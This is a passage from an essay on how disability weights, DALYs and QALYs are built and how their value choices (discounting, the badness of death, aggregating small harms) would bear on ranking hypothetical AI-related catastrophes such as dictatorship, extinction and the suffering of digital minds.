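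### The weights in use now

Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. They also rewrote 30 health state descriptions, some of which had left out important symptoms. Most weights barely changed, but a few of the rewritten descriptions made a large difference.

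| Health state | Weight in the 2010 study | Weight in the 2013 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mild hearing loss | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Severe depression | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Acute schizophrenia | 0.756 | 0.778 |

The new description of complete hearing loss mentioned difficulty in communicating and relating to other people, and the one for spinal cord injury mentioned incontinence. Anyone who had pictured these conditions accurately would already have taken these effects into account, so respondents seem to have judged the brief descriptions more than the conditions themselves.

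The 2013 study also tested whether duration matters. Some respondents imagined that both people in a pair would be ill for a week, and others that both would be ill for life. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.98, which shows that the relative severity of illnesses hardly depends on how long they last. But since both people in each pair were ill for equally long, it does not show that ten years of an illness are ten times as bad as one year.

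The researchers asked the questions about health programmes again in Europe, but a separate analysis suggested that the answers were not valid. The researchers reused the answers from the 2010 web survey instead, so the position of death on the scale still depended on that one sample.

IHME's current system builds on these surveys. Its *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* covers 440 health states, including combinations of conditions. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the 2021 estimates, traces the weights to the same surveys in nine countries and on the web. The 2023 round closely followed the 2021 methods, so its weights very probably come from those surveys too.

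### Health loss and welfare loss

Before 2010, blindness had a disability weight of 0.60. In the 2010 study it fell to about 0.20, and infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. One likely reason is that respondents were asked "who is healthier?", and a blind person can be in excellent health. Critics argue that this question undervalues permanent disabilities, which can change a person's life profoundly without making them ill.

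Salomon and colleagues deliberately chose to measure health rather than welfare. An impairment's effect on someone's welfare also depends on many other things, such as insurance and support from other people, so weights for welfare would probably vary more between countries. They also point out that governments give health a special status, with provisions on health in 135 national constitutions. A health ministry can reasonably want to know how much health its population is losing, even if other things matter too.

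But health and welfare are hard to separate in practice. The weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold when the description mentioned relationships with other people, which most of us would count as part of welfare. The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further, arguing that there is no quantity of health for these surveys to measure. Schroeder finds the argument persuasive.

The defence works for a health ministry but not for a comparison of catastrophes. Someone in perfect health under a dictatorship has a disability weight of 0, so a DALY count of scenario O would show no loss unless the regime made people ill or killed them. The 0.7 in that scenario has to come from a measure of how well people's lives go.

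QALY weights are somewhat closer to such a measure because they reflect preferences about daily life, but they cover only health-related quality of life. Turner and colleagues mention two broader alternatives. One is the WELLBY, a unit based on how satisfied or happy people say they are. The other is to assess what people are actually free to do and be, which would at least measure the loss of freedom directly.

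### Who should judge a disability

Healthy people often imagine a disability as worse than disabled people find it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described how people who become paraplegic suffer greatly at first, but over time their attention shifts from their disability to the rest of their lives. A survey of the general public mostly records the reactions of people who have not gone through this adjustment.

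That seems to be a good reason to ask disabled people instead. But adaptation can also hide a loss. Schroeder gives two cases. A newly blind woman at first thinks her life is ruined, then learns to do most things without help and decides that blindness makes little difference. Her later judgement seems the better guide. A gifted violinist who hoped to be an international soloist loses some of her hearing. She eventually learns to be content with scraping by in a regional orchestra, but that doesn't show that she lost nothing.

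The usual argument for asking the public is that taxpayers' money is being spent, so their values should guide how. This supports the public's right to decide, but it doesn't make the public's picture of blindness any more accurate. Many health agencies use a compromise in which patients describe their condition on a standard questionnaire and the public's values determine the weight of each answer. This improves the description, but someone still has to decide which kinds of adaptation make a life better and which only lower a person's hopes. The same question arises when judging the lives of people who have always lived under a tyranny.

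### Whether disabled people's life-years count for less

Suppose two patients each need an operation that would let them live another ten years. One is blind, and both are otherwise healthy. If each year of blindness counts as a loss of 0.187 healthy years, the operation gives the sighted patient 10 healthy years and the blind patient 8.13. A hospital that could afford only one operation and wanted to maximise healthy years would always choose the sighted patient, which many people regard as discrimination.

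Schroeder's distinction between a measure and its use offers a partial defence. Someone who measures the floor area of an apartment isn't claiming that a square foot of closet is worth as much as a square foot of kitchen. They make that claim only if they choose an apartment by area alone. Similarly, we can measure how much blindness reduces health without concluding that hospitals should save sighted people first. The defence is weaker for the 1996 weights, because the panel produced some of them by judging whose lives it was more valuable to extend.

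A smaller weight for blindness would reduce the bias, but it would also make curing blindness seem less worthwhile. If the weight is w, a year of extra life for a blind person counts as 1 − w and a year of restored sight counts as w. The two add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

Another solution is to count each extra year of life as 1, whatever the patient's health. But then an operation that saved a blind person's life and restored their sight would count as 1.187 per year, more than saving the life of someone who could already see. Economists have also proposed giving extra weight to gains for severely ill people, or reporting separately who gains and who loses. These methods give up the rule that every QALY has the same value.

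A similar problem arises with oppression. If a year under the dictatorship in scenario O is worth 0.7, then maximising good life-years means giving 30% less weight to saving someone who lives under it than to saving someone free. Almost nobody would choose whom to rescue that way, but we can still use 0.7 to describe how much worse the dictatorship makes people's lives.

### One set of weights for every society

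Paraplegia has the same disability weight in a mountain village without wheelchairs as in a city with ramps and lifts, even though living with it is different in each place. Abdi and colleagues cite a household survey in Cape Town whose weights differed significantly from the 2010 set, and a study of hospital treatments in India in which the choice of weights substantially changed the estimated benefits.

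Christopher Murray, one of the DALY's designers, defended uniform weights on egalitarian grounds. He thought the burden of a condition should depend only on the condition and the person's age and sex, not on, say, how rich they are. Uniform weights also let researchers compare countries without surveying each one. The high correlations in the 2010 study support uniform weights, although critics reply that people agreed only because the question was so narrow. Both sides may be right, since respondents in Tanzania and on the web could agree about which of two people is healthier and still disagree about how much worse the other person's life is.

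### Value choices in the arithmetic

Even if everyone agreed on the disability weights, calculating DALYs would require other moral choices. Schroeder identifies eight moral choices that researchers have made, counting only features that the designers adopted for moral or social reasons. One is how to value health states, and the other seven are easier to overlook.

One choice is which life expectancy to use when counting the years lost to a death. Murray applied the same one everywhere. He considered it unfair to estimate how long each person would otherwise have lived, because the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali would then have counted as a smaller loss than that of a 40-year-old woman in Paris, who had a higher life expectancy. The designers decided separately whether men and women should have the same life expectancy.

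Another choice is how to combine the weights when one person has several conditions. Two conditions weighted 0.2 each add up to 0.4, but the 2010 round combined them into 0.36, on the assumption that the second takes away a fifth of the health left after the first. Murray had rejected this method in the 1990 estimates because a new disability would then count for less in someone who already had one.

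How causes are grouped also affects the ranking. In the 2010 results, lung cancer was the highest-ranking cancer, in 22nd place. If the researchers had put all cancers together, cancer would have been first. Grouping affects a list of AI risks in the same way. "Global dictatorship" might come first as a single entry, but much lower if the list separated dictatorships that begin with a coup from those that begin with an election.

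The designers also had to choose whether to count illness in the year it begins or in the years people live with it. The remaining two choices on Schroeder's list are age-weighting and discounting. The 1990 estimates gave a year of healthy life the most weight at age 25 and less in childhood and old age, on the grounds that society depends more on people at some ages than at others. They also discounted healthy years more the further in the future they fell.

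The Global Burden of Disease study has since dropped both practices, but guidelines for comparing health programmes still commonly recommend a discount rate of 3% a year. This makes a moderate difference over a few decades, but it can reverse a ranking over a million years. Suppose that scenarios O and S both begin now and that it is legitimate to add up losses across individuals. Without discounting, the loss is 2,400 trillion good life-years in O and 100 trillion in S, so O is 24 times as bad. At 3% a year, a million years count for only as much as about 33 undiscounted years. The loss is then about 80 billion good life-years in O and 32 trillion in S, so S is roughly 400 times as bad.

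Schroeder is sympathetic to including moral values in DALYs as long as users know which ones, and does not conclude that researchers should abandon the measure. Turner and colleagues add that a government without QALYs or DALYs would still face the same trade-offs. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, analysts handle the disagreement over discounting by presenting their results once with a discount rate of zero for health benefits and once with a rate of 3%. Someone comparing catastrophes could do the same, and would see that the order of O and S depends on the discount rate.

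### Which catastrophes respondents could picture

All four kinds of question require respondents to picture both states they are comparing. The change in the weight for hearing loss shows that this is difficult even for a common condition. When respondents saw the same pair of descriptions twice in one survey, 29% changed their answer.

*Diffuse harm* comes closest to meeting the condition. People know what it is like to be a little more confused or a little less skilled, and a survey could describe such a loss in 35 words. The 1% loss in scenario D equals the weight for mild hearing loss in the 2013 study. However, the uncertainty interval for that weight runs from 0.004 to 0.019. For eight billion people over 40 years, that interval gives a range of about 1.3 billion to 6.1 billion lost life-years.

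*Oppression* partly meets the condition. Many people have lived both under a dictatorship and in a free country, and researchers could ask them how many years of freedom would be as good as ten years under the regime. Their answers could provide a weight for one year of one person's life under such a regime. They would be less informative about a regime with AI surveillance that no past dictator had. Nobody has experienced a dictatorship that their descendants could never escape.

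*Extinction* is harder to place on the scale, even though death is already there. The respondents in 2010 were thinking of individual deaths in a world that would continue. Multiplying one such death by eight billion counts the loss to people alive now but leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Respondents also can't imagine living in a state of extinction, because nobody would be alive to experience it. They can say how bad they think an empty future would be, but that is a moral judgement rather than a report of what something is like.

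For the *suffering of digital minds*, respondents could only imagine a human in pain, and we don't know whether a digital mind's experience resembles that. Researchers might one day ask the minds themselves, but would first need evidence that the answers reflected what the minds felt and not what their developers had trained them to say.

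## Whether deaths and disabilities can be added together

A DALY total adds the years that some people live with a disability to the years that others lose by dying. This assumes that both are amounts of the same thing. Solberg, Norheim and Barra (2018) doubt this in *The disvalue of death in the global burden of disease*.

A disability happens to someone who is alive, lasts for a time, and usually has effects that the person feels. Years lost to death are counted only once a life has ended, and nobody lives through them, so it is unclear whether they burden any individual at all. If they do not, adding them to years of disability is like adding apples and oranges, a comparison from *Life and Death* (2017), a short summary by the same authors. The argument is about being dead rather than dying, since any pain before death counts as disability.

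In the earlier example of an epidemic, ten deaths accounted for 400 DALYs and 1,000 year-long cases of blindness for 187. The objection is to adding these figures to get 587. Someone could accept that the two figures have no common unit and still judge the ten deaths to be worse than the 1,000 cases of blindness, so the objection does not by itself establish incommensurability in Raz's sense.

### Two ways to defend the sum

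Solberg and colleagues consider three responses and find only one tenable, which is to treat disability and death as *counterfactual harms*. A counterfactual harm is the difference between the life someone has and the life they would otherwise have had. A blind woman is in worse health than she would be with her sight, and a woman who dies at 40 has fewer years of life than if she had survived. In an interview with Sivertsen, *When is the worst time to die?*, Solberg explained that when we ask whether a death was tragic, we compare one possible life with another, not life with death.

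In a published reply, Schroeder grants the inconsistency for the sake of argument and asks why it should matter. An index of school excellence can combine two separate goals, because its purpose is to reflect how much we care about each. The DALY could be an index of that kind. It already mixes two methods of counting, since it counts all the years lost to the ten deaths in the year of the epidemic but counts the blindness one year at a time. Schroeder favours this mixture.

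This defence works if people who use DALYs openly treat them as a statement of values. But the IHME website has compared its DALY data to gross domestic product, and Solberg and colleagues suggest that presenting the DALY as mostly descriptive may be its greatest weakness. The good life-year in the worked examples can also be an index, but then the rule that a year lost to death equals two years at half their value is a moral choice that its users have to defend.

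### Whether death harms the person who dies

The counterfactual defence implies an answer to the old and disputed question of whether death is bad for the person who dies. Epicurus held that it is not, because "when death comes, then we do not exist" (translation quoted in Solberg and Gamlund 2019, *How Should We Evaluate Deaths?*).

*The badness of death and priorities in health* (Solberg and Gamlund, 2016) sets out and rejects two modern Epicurean arguments that death is not bad for the person who dies. According to the experience argument, something can be bad for us only if we experience it as bad, and the dead experience nothing. According to the time argument, a harm must be bad for someone at some time, but death does not harm people while they are alive, and afterwards nobody is left to harm.

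Most philosophers who work on the question prefer the *deprivation account*, which Thomas Nagel proposed in 1970. On this view, death is bad for people when it deprives them of good life they would otherwise have had. Solberg and Gamlund respond to the experience argument by pointing out that cancer is bad for a patient before anyone detects it. An Epicurean could reply that the patient will feel its effects later. An affair that the betrayed partner never discovers is a better example, though an Epicurean may deny that it does any harm. Solberg and Gamlund respond to the time argument with the example of a successful vaccination, which benefits someone even though the benefit of not falling ill occurs at no particular moment.

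In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Cushing defends the Epicurean position and asks its opponents to specify whom death harms, what the harm is and when it occurs.

Epicureans can still say that a death is bad for family, friends and society. But if those were the only reasons to save lives, an orphan with no friends and no job would have very little claim to a life-saving operation. Solberg and Gamlund regard this as a serious objection, though an Epicurean might accept so large a departure from medical practice. A health ministry that uses DALYs has already rejected the Epicurean view, because the years a death adds to the total don't depend on whether anyone mourns.

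### Which deaths count, and for how much

Anyone who measures death by what it takes away has to say what would have happened otherwise. The Global Burden of Disease study applies a single life expectancy to everyone. In the 2015 round it was 86.6 years, so a newborn's death added 86.6 DALYs and a 20-year-old's added 66.6 (Campbell 2025, *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*). On the deprivation account, the loss depends instead on what would have happened to the particular person who died. A man of 40 with advanced cancer who dies in a car crash may have lost only a few months, but the standard method adds 46.6 years. *Premature Death as a Normative Concept* gives this dependence on the individual as a reason why the deprivation account is hard to apply to whole populations.

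The method also has to set the point at which a death starts to count. Global health statistics treat a death just after birth as the greatest possible loss and a stillbirth as no loss. There were about 2.6 million stillbirths in 2015. If each counted as much as the death of a newborn, they would add roughly 225 million DALYs a year, equal to 8% of the world total for 2023.

Solberg and Gamlund want to include stillbirths, but not necessarily at full weight. They are sympathetic to the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *time-relative interest account*, which Ehlert (2024), in *Severity and death*, writes as

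badness of death = wellbeing lost × strength of the person's connection to that future

Suppose a doctor can save either a newborn who would live another 80 years or a 15-year-old who would live another 65. If only the years matter, the doctor should save the newborn. McMahan believes that many of us would save the 15-year-old, who has a much stronger connection to their own future. Under the formula, saving the 15-year-old is also better if the newborn's connection is less than about 81% as strong as the teenager's.

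Researchers have not settled how measures such as the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) should value deaths. Solberg leads a project on this question at the University of Oslo, which runs until 2029.

### States worse than death

If death is bad because of the good life it takes away, it can also be good for someone whose remaining life would be bad enough. Negative QALY weights allow for this.

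To find such a weight, researchers can ask people to compare immediate death with ten more years of life, some of them in the bad state and the rest in full health. Suppose a respondent finds eight bad years followed by two healthy ones exactly as good as dying now. The ten years together are then worth 0:

8 × weight + 2 × 1 = 0, so the weight is −0.25

Another respondent might refuse even three months in the bad state unless 9.75 healthy years followed, which implies a weight of −39. When British researchers used this method in the 1990s, they rescaled the negative answers so that none could fall below −1, because a few extreme answers would otherwise have had far more influence than the rest. The worst state on their final list had a weight of −0.594. Respondents decided which states were worse than death, but the rescaling greatly affected how much worse those states were rated.

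Epicureans have trouble with negative weights as well as lost years. *Epicureanism and euthanasia* argues that if death cannot harm us, it cannot benefit a patient in prolonged agony either. An Epicurean can agree that the agony is terrible, but not that the patient would be better off dead.

### The cap on disability weights

Disability weights have no equivalent of a negative QALY weight. They stop at 1, which *Differences across the lifespan between females and males*, a paper from the Global Burden of Disease study, calls "fatal severity". This limit makes sense if the DALY measures only lost health, because a dead person has no health and nobody can have less than that.

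The surveys behind the weights could not have identified a state worse than death. In the 2010 study's questions about health programmes, respondents always chose between preventing 1,000 deaths and preventing at least 1,500 cases of an illness. Respondents who thought the illness was worse than death could have expressed that view only if the number of cases had been below 1,000.

Suffering also has surprisingly little effect on some of the weights. Terminal illness has a weight of 0.569 with constant untreated pain and 0.540 with pain relief. *The Tango of Ethics* criticises both DALYs and QALYs for not measuring suffering itself.

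The cap matters when comparing killing people with tormenting them. Suppose one regime painlessly kills a million people and another torments 600,000 for the rest of their lives. Everyone involved has 40 years left and would otherwise have spent them in full health. The killings eliminate 40 million healthy years. The loss from the torment depends on how far below full health a year can fall on the scale.

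| Value of a year of torment | Loss from tormenting 600,000 people | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the lowest a DALY allows | 24 million healthy years | Killing |
| −0.594, the lowest British QALY weight | 38 million | Killing, by a small margin |
| −1 | 48 million | Torment |
| −39, the most extreme answer before rescaling | 960 million | Torment, by a factor of 24 |

With the cap, tormenting people for the rest of their lives can never be worse than killing the same people at once, however intense the torment. A DALY count also can't show any benefit from ending the torment. Deleting the trillion digital minds in scenario S after 50 years would prevent a loss of 50 trillion good life-years. But if the minds had a disability weight of 1, deleting them would leave the DALY total unchanged, because 50 years lost to death count the same as 50 years of torment.

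### Herlitz's two technologies

Even without the cap, every pair of harms would still have an exact exchange rate. The philosopher Anders Herlitz argues that many such rates do not exist. In *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (2025), Herlitz calls two things incommensurable if we cannot determine that either is better or that they are equally good. This definition is slightly wider than Raz's because it leaves open whether the cause is incomparability, vagueness, uncertainty or parity.

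Herlitz applies the small-improvement argument to health care, which relieves pain, treats depression and saves lives. Unless one of these benefits has lexical priority over another, curing some number of headaches must be neither better nor worse than saving one life. If any two benefits can be ranked as better, worse or equal, curing that many headaches is exactly as good as saving the life, and curing them and adding one dollar is better. Some number of years with hangnails would also be exactly as bad as some number of years with debilitating depression, and taking one second off the hangnails would make them the lesser harm. Saving some number of 100-year-olds would be exactly as good as saving one 5-year-old, and curing one headache as well would make saving the 100-year-olds better.

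Anyone who doubts that a dollar, a second or a headache could settle these comparisons has to accept that some health benefits are incommensurable. A defender of complete rankings might reply that no number of headaches is exactly as bad as the loss of a life, and that at some point one more headache changes which is worse, but this is no easier to believe than the claim that a headache could settle the comparison.

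The same argument applies to fairness. A planner may care about both total health and how equally people share it, without always putting one first. Some pairs of policies will then be incommensurable, even if the planner can measure the health gains perfectly.

To show what this means for QALYs, Herlitz imagines three medical technologies. P extends patients' lives by 10 years and improves their quality of life by 0.2 for 8 years. Q extends their lives by 8 years and improves their quality of life by 0.5 for 8 years. Q− is the same as Q but extends life by only 7 years.

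| Technology | Gain in quality of life | Extra years of life | Total QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| Q | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Q− | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 7 | 11 |

Someone who maximises QALYs will choose Q over P. The margin is small, and it assumes that a QALY gained through better health is worth as much as one gained through longer life. If it were worth less than five sixths as much, P would be the better choice.

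**Reporting two numbers.** One response is to describe each technology by its gain in quality and its gain in length, without adding them. Q− is then worse than Q at the same cost, but neither P nor Q is better than the other. A planner could choose any option that isn't worse than an alternative. A health service could also set a separate threshold for each kind of benefit, for example by paying for any medicine that provides either one extra year of life or 1.5 QALYs of better quality for every $30,000.

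Herlitz's main objection is that this permits *value leakage*, in which choices that are each justified add up to a bad result. Suppose one hospital can buy either treatment X or treatment Y, and another can buy either Y or a version of X that costs $10 less. Y is incommensurable with both versions of X, so the first hospital is permitted to buy the expensive X and the second is permitted to buy Y. If the first had bought Y and the second had bought the cheaper X, patients would have received the same treatments for $10 less. After a thousand such pairs of decisions, the health system has wasted $10,000. Another worry is that when several options are permissible, decision makers may choose between them out of prejudice against certain patients.

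**Keeping one number.** The other response is to keep using a single scale, which means picking one sharpening of "healthier" and applying it everywhere. The planner accepts that the scale is sometimes inaccurate, but it should still get the clear cases right, such as that paraplegia is worse than a headache. This prevents the leakage. If the scale ranks the expensive X at least as high as Y, the second hospital must buy the cheap X. If it ranks Y higher, the first hospital must buy Y.

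But the scale then gives planners a reason to prefer one treatment that they didn't have before, purely because a single number is convenient. The choice of scale is also arbitrary. If A is better than B, and C is incommensurable with both, one acceptable scale puts C at the top and another puts it at the bottom. Better surveys can correct many other faults in QALYs but not this one, because any single scale has to rank every outcome against every other.

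Herlitz finds neither response very appealing and does not recommend one over the other. Leakage is a smaller problem for a single foundation, which can keep track of its own decisions, than for dozens of governments and charities that act independently. Reporting deaths and lost freedom separately would be more honest than reporting one total, but it could also waste more money, because most spending on AI risk comes from many funders acting independently.

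### Stretching the scale to extinction

The Lancet Commission on 21st-Century Global Threats to Health intends to assess future threats, including human extinction, by the number of DALYs they can be expected to cause. Campbell asks what could justify trying to minimise DALYs over such a long period, and examines three answers.

Averting DALYs normally makes particular people healthier than they would have been, but not when a policy changes who is born. During the Zika epidemic of 2015 and 2016, health authorities advised couples to delay pregnancy because the virus can cause microcephaly, in which babies have small heads and underdeveloped brains. Each case in Brazil caused about 30 DALYs, so the advice may have averted many. But a child conceived months later is a different child, so the advice led to healthier children being born instead of sicker ones, without improving any child's health.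 Over a century or two, most policies change who exists so thoroughly that preventing an extinction at the end of that period might make no particular person healthier.

Perhaps fewer DALYs are good because they bring the world closer to an ideal in which everyone lives to a great age in full health. Then it doesn't matter who the people are, but every ordinary life falls short of the ideal and adds DALYs. Campbell describes a fertility treatment that averts 5 DALYs for a couple. If their child lives to 80, the child's death adds 6.6 DALYs, so on this view the treatment makes the world's health worse by 1.6 DALYs.

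This answer is absurd when applied to extinction. In scenario E, eight billion people each lose 40 years, a total of 320 billion DALYs. If humanity survives and goes on losing 2.80 billion DALYs a year, as it did in 2023, it will pass that total in about 114 years. Anyone trying to minimise DALYs over a period longer than that would prefer immediate extinction.

Campbell's third answer is to count the years of healthy life that exist because of a policy, whoever lives them. He thinks this is the only reasonable choice when assessing extinction. This method also implies that a government can reduce the burden of disease by increasing the population, and that people who never exist suffer a loss of health. Many people think, as the philosopher Jan Narveson put it, that we should be "neutral about making happy people".

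Some versions of the DALY explicitly exclude such losses. Schroeder (2012), in *Incidence, prevalence, and hybrid approaches to calculating disability-adjusted life years*, considers a version that counts only ill health and missing years within a given period. In this version, infertility adds a small number of DALYs for the person who has it, but none for the healthy years their children would have had.

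The deprivation account doesn't fill this gap, because it explains only why death is bad for people who have lived. Someone who is never born does not die and is not deprived of anything. Epicureans can count even less, because they normally explain why a death is bad by its effects on survivors, and a painless extinction leaves no survivors.

Whether extinction ranks as worse than oppression depends on whether we count the lives of people who would never be born. In scenario E, extinction eliminates 8,000 trillion good life-years, of which people alive today lose only 320 billion, or one in 25,000. In scenario O, a mild dictatorship eliminates 2,400 trillion. If we measure only how far the people who exist fall short of a good life, the dictatorship is 7,500 times as bad as extinction. If we count every good year that never happens, extinction is more than three times as bad as the dictatorship.

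## Whether many small harms can outweigh a few great ones

In scenario D, everyone alive loses 1% of the value of each year for 40 years. Each person loses 0.4 good life-years, or slightly less than five months, and eight billion people together lose 3.2 billion. The total would be the same if 80 million people, about the population of Germany, suddenly died 40 years early, so a life-year count treats the two outcomes as equally bad.

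Even someone who accepts the unit may find it wrong to say that many small harms can outweigh a few great ones. They may agree that losing 1% of a year's value a hundred times is as bad as losing one whole year if the same person bears all the losses, but doubt that the losses of different people can be added up in this way.

### Full aggregation

Some philosophers think that enough small harms outweigh any great one. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild headaches. He is addressing consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes. Non-consequentialists could agree that so many headaches are worse than a death and still think it wrong to kill anyone to prevent them.

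Norcross argues step by step from small harms to large ones. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but a billion headaches are worse than one sprain. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle. The same seems true of each more serious harm, up to mutilation and death. Suppose "worse than" is *transitive*, meaning that whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C. Then some number of headaches is worse than one death.

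One can resist this conclusion and keep transitivity by claiming that some harm in the sequence is worse than any number of the harms below it. Death is the obvious candidate, but then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks seriously about this claim believes it.

Norcross also points out that most people already accept a similar trade. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States every year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Norcross considers the reply that nobody can tell which victims a lower limit would have saved, but he does not see why that should matter morally. A better reply is that drivers who run the extra risk also benefit from the extra speed, while people who die so that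 others can avoid a headache get nothing in return.

### No aggregation

The philosopher John Taurek took the opposite position in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek saw no duty to save the five, and suggested tossing a coin to give all six the same chance. He argued that if the five die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great.

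In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) explains the general worry that treating many small harms as one enormous complaint means imagining a person who experiences the total, when no such person exists. In scenario D, nobody loses more than 0.4 good life-years, so if we compare losses one person at a time, a single early death is more serious than anything that happens to anyone in D.

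Comparing people one at a time also gives no reason to think extinction worse than one death, because nobody in scenario E loses more than a person who dies in an ordinary accident. Some philosophers avoid this result by letting equal harms cancel out. One death on each side cancels, and the deaths left over make 80 million deaths worse than one. This approach still implies that saving one person from death takes priority over saving a whole country from paralysis.

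### Limited aggregation

Many people want to add up serious harms but not trivial ones. The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait for the match to end, he will suffer for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. He also suggests, more tentatively, that harms such as blindness or paralysis could outweigh a death if enough people faced them.

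*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) turns these judgements into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain from it and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is *relevant* only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should then choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

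Voorhoeve counts a harm as relevant to a death if a person facing that harm, favouring themselves as much as morality allows, could permissibly prevent it instead of saving a stranger's life. Paraplegia is relevant because it would be permissible to save yourself from it and let the stranger die, but toenail fungus is irrelevant because it would be indecent to cure your own instead of saving the stranger.

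### The Dutch proposal

In 2006 the Dutch Council for Public Health and Health Care proposed applying similar ideas to public health insurance. Voorhoeve (2020), in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, examines the plan. The state would pay nothing to treat a condition with an annual burden below 0.1 DALY. For more serious conditions, it would pay up to a limit:

maximum spending per DALY averted = annual burden × €80,000

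An annual burden of 1 is as bad as death. About 27% of Europeans have toenail fungus, but its burden is below the threshold for being weighed against a young person's life, so no number of cases could outweigh one such life.

Erectile dysfunction has a burden of 0.1, which just reaches the threshold. Ten years of it amount to 1 DALY, which the state would pay up to €8,000 to prevent. Saving a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years averts 60 DALYs at €80,000 each, or €4.8 million. The state would therefore pay as much to spare 600 men ten years of erectile dysfunction as to save one 20-year-old. Paraplegia has a burden of 0.3, and curing 12 young people of it would take priority over saving that life.

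The Dutch government at first rejected the proposal. A new coalition adopted both parts in outline in 2012.

Voorhoeve supports the general approach but thinks the threshold should apply to the loss over a whole life. A 20-year-old with a burden of 0.09 a year who lives to 80 will lose 5.4 healthy years. Morality doesn't require him to give up five years of his life to save a stranger, so his claim is relevant when weighed against a death, yet the Council would refuse to pay for his treatment. Voorhoeve tentatively suggests that the threshold should be no higher than a lifetime loss of 0.33 DALY, or four months of healthy life.

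This makes a great difference to scenario D, where the annual loss of 0.01 is far below the Council's threshold but the lifetime loss of 0.4 is slightly above Voorhoeve's. He could therefore count the lifetime loss, even against a death.

| Rule | How many deaths, each 40 years early, are as serious as scenario D |
|---|---|
| Add up good life-years | 80 million |
| Use the Dutch spending formula without a threshold | 800,000 |
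| Ignore annual losses below 0.1 | None: preventing even one death comes first |
| Ignore lifetime losses below 0.33 | Possibly very many, depending on the weight of severe losses |

The second row is much lower than the first because the formula counts a year's loss in D as only a hundredth of a year lost to death. If people lost 0.8% of each year instead of 1%, each person's lifetime loss would be 0.32, just below the threshold. The last row would then change completely, because no number of such losses could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve accepts that the threshold is vague, but a funder who relied on it would need to measure diffuse harms far more accurately than anyone can.

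There is some evidence that other people share Voorhoeve's judgements. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, 64% said that no number of headaches should take priority over a young person's life but some number of cases of paraplegia should. Respondents had chosen to take part, so they were probably unusually interested in the question. In a study of 827 members of the general public, about 20% said that no number of cases of foot paralysis should take priority over a case of quadriplegia but some number of cases of paraplegia should. Voorhoeve calls the evidence low-quality, partly because respondents had little time to think.

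John Broome objects that hospitals already act as if small harms add up. They give out painkillers for headaches, though the money spent on these would eventually be enough to cure a few people of severe illnesses. Voorhoeve replies that keeping patients comfortable can help them recover, and that minor conditions sometimes have serious complications, as when toenail fungus leads to a dangerous infection. Treating everyone may also cost less than identifying the patients at risk.

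People who refuse to add up small harms can still object to AI misinformation and discrimination because of what they do to those worst affected. Misinformation may leave most people only a little more confused, but someone may refuse a vaccine because of it and die. A biased hiring system may do most applicants little harm but keep a few out of work for years.

### The spectrum argument

Norcross's sequence of harms belongs to a family that philosophers call spectrum arguments. Stuart Rachels devised one about pain, which Larry Temkin developed. Imagine several enormously long lives that are otherwise equally happy. Life A contains two years of excruciating torture. Life B contains four years of pain that is slightly less intense, and life C contains eight years of pain slightly milder than that. After 24 such steps, life Y contains more than 33 million years of a mildly annoying hangnail.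 Four claims seem plausible:

1. Each life in the series is worse than the one before, because the pain is only slightly milder and lasts twice as long.
2. Small steps of this kind can lead all the way from torture to a hangnail.
3. Two years of torture are worse than a hangnail of any duration.
4. "Worse than" is transitive.

From claims 1, 2 and 4 it follows that Y is worse than A, but claim 3 implies that A is worse than Y.

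A similar series leads to scenario D. Suppose 100 people die 40 years early. It seems worse if 150 people each lose 90% of the value of those 40 years, and worse again if 225 people each lose 81%. At each step the loss per person falls by a tenth and the number of people rises by half. After 44 steps, about 5.6 billion people lose slightly less than 1% each. Scenario D is worse than that, because it affects more people and each of them loses slightly more. If every step is correct and "worse than" is transitive, scenario D is worse than 100 deaths.

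Norcross rejects claim 3. He doubts that anyone can trust their intuitions about pains that last for millions of years, and he offers a counterexample to the idea that only something like torture can be worse than torture. He describes fifty years of tasteless food, dull work, unpleasant colleagues, a lumpy bed and a constant hangnail. With enough such annoyances, the life would not be worth living, and so would be worse than a long, happy life that included two years of torture, even though nothing in it resembled torture.

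Temkin and Rachels reject transitivity. Norcross illustrates what this involves with a runaway trolley that the driver can send down any of three tracks. On the first it will kill one person, on the second it will break a million people's legs, and on the third it will give ten billion people a mild headache. Suppose the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs are less bad than the headaches, and the headaches are less bad than the death. Then whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better. A foundation that ranked catastrophes this way would likewise have no best project to fund.

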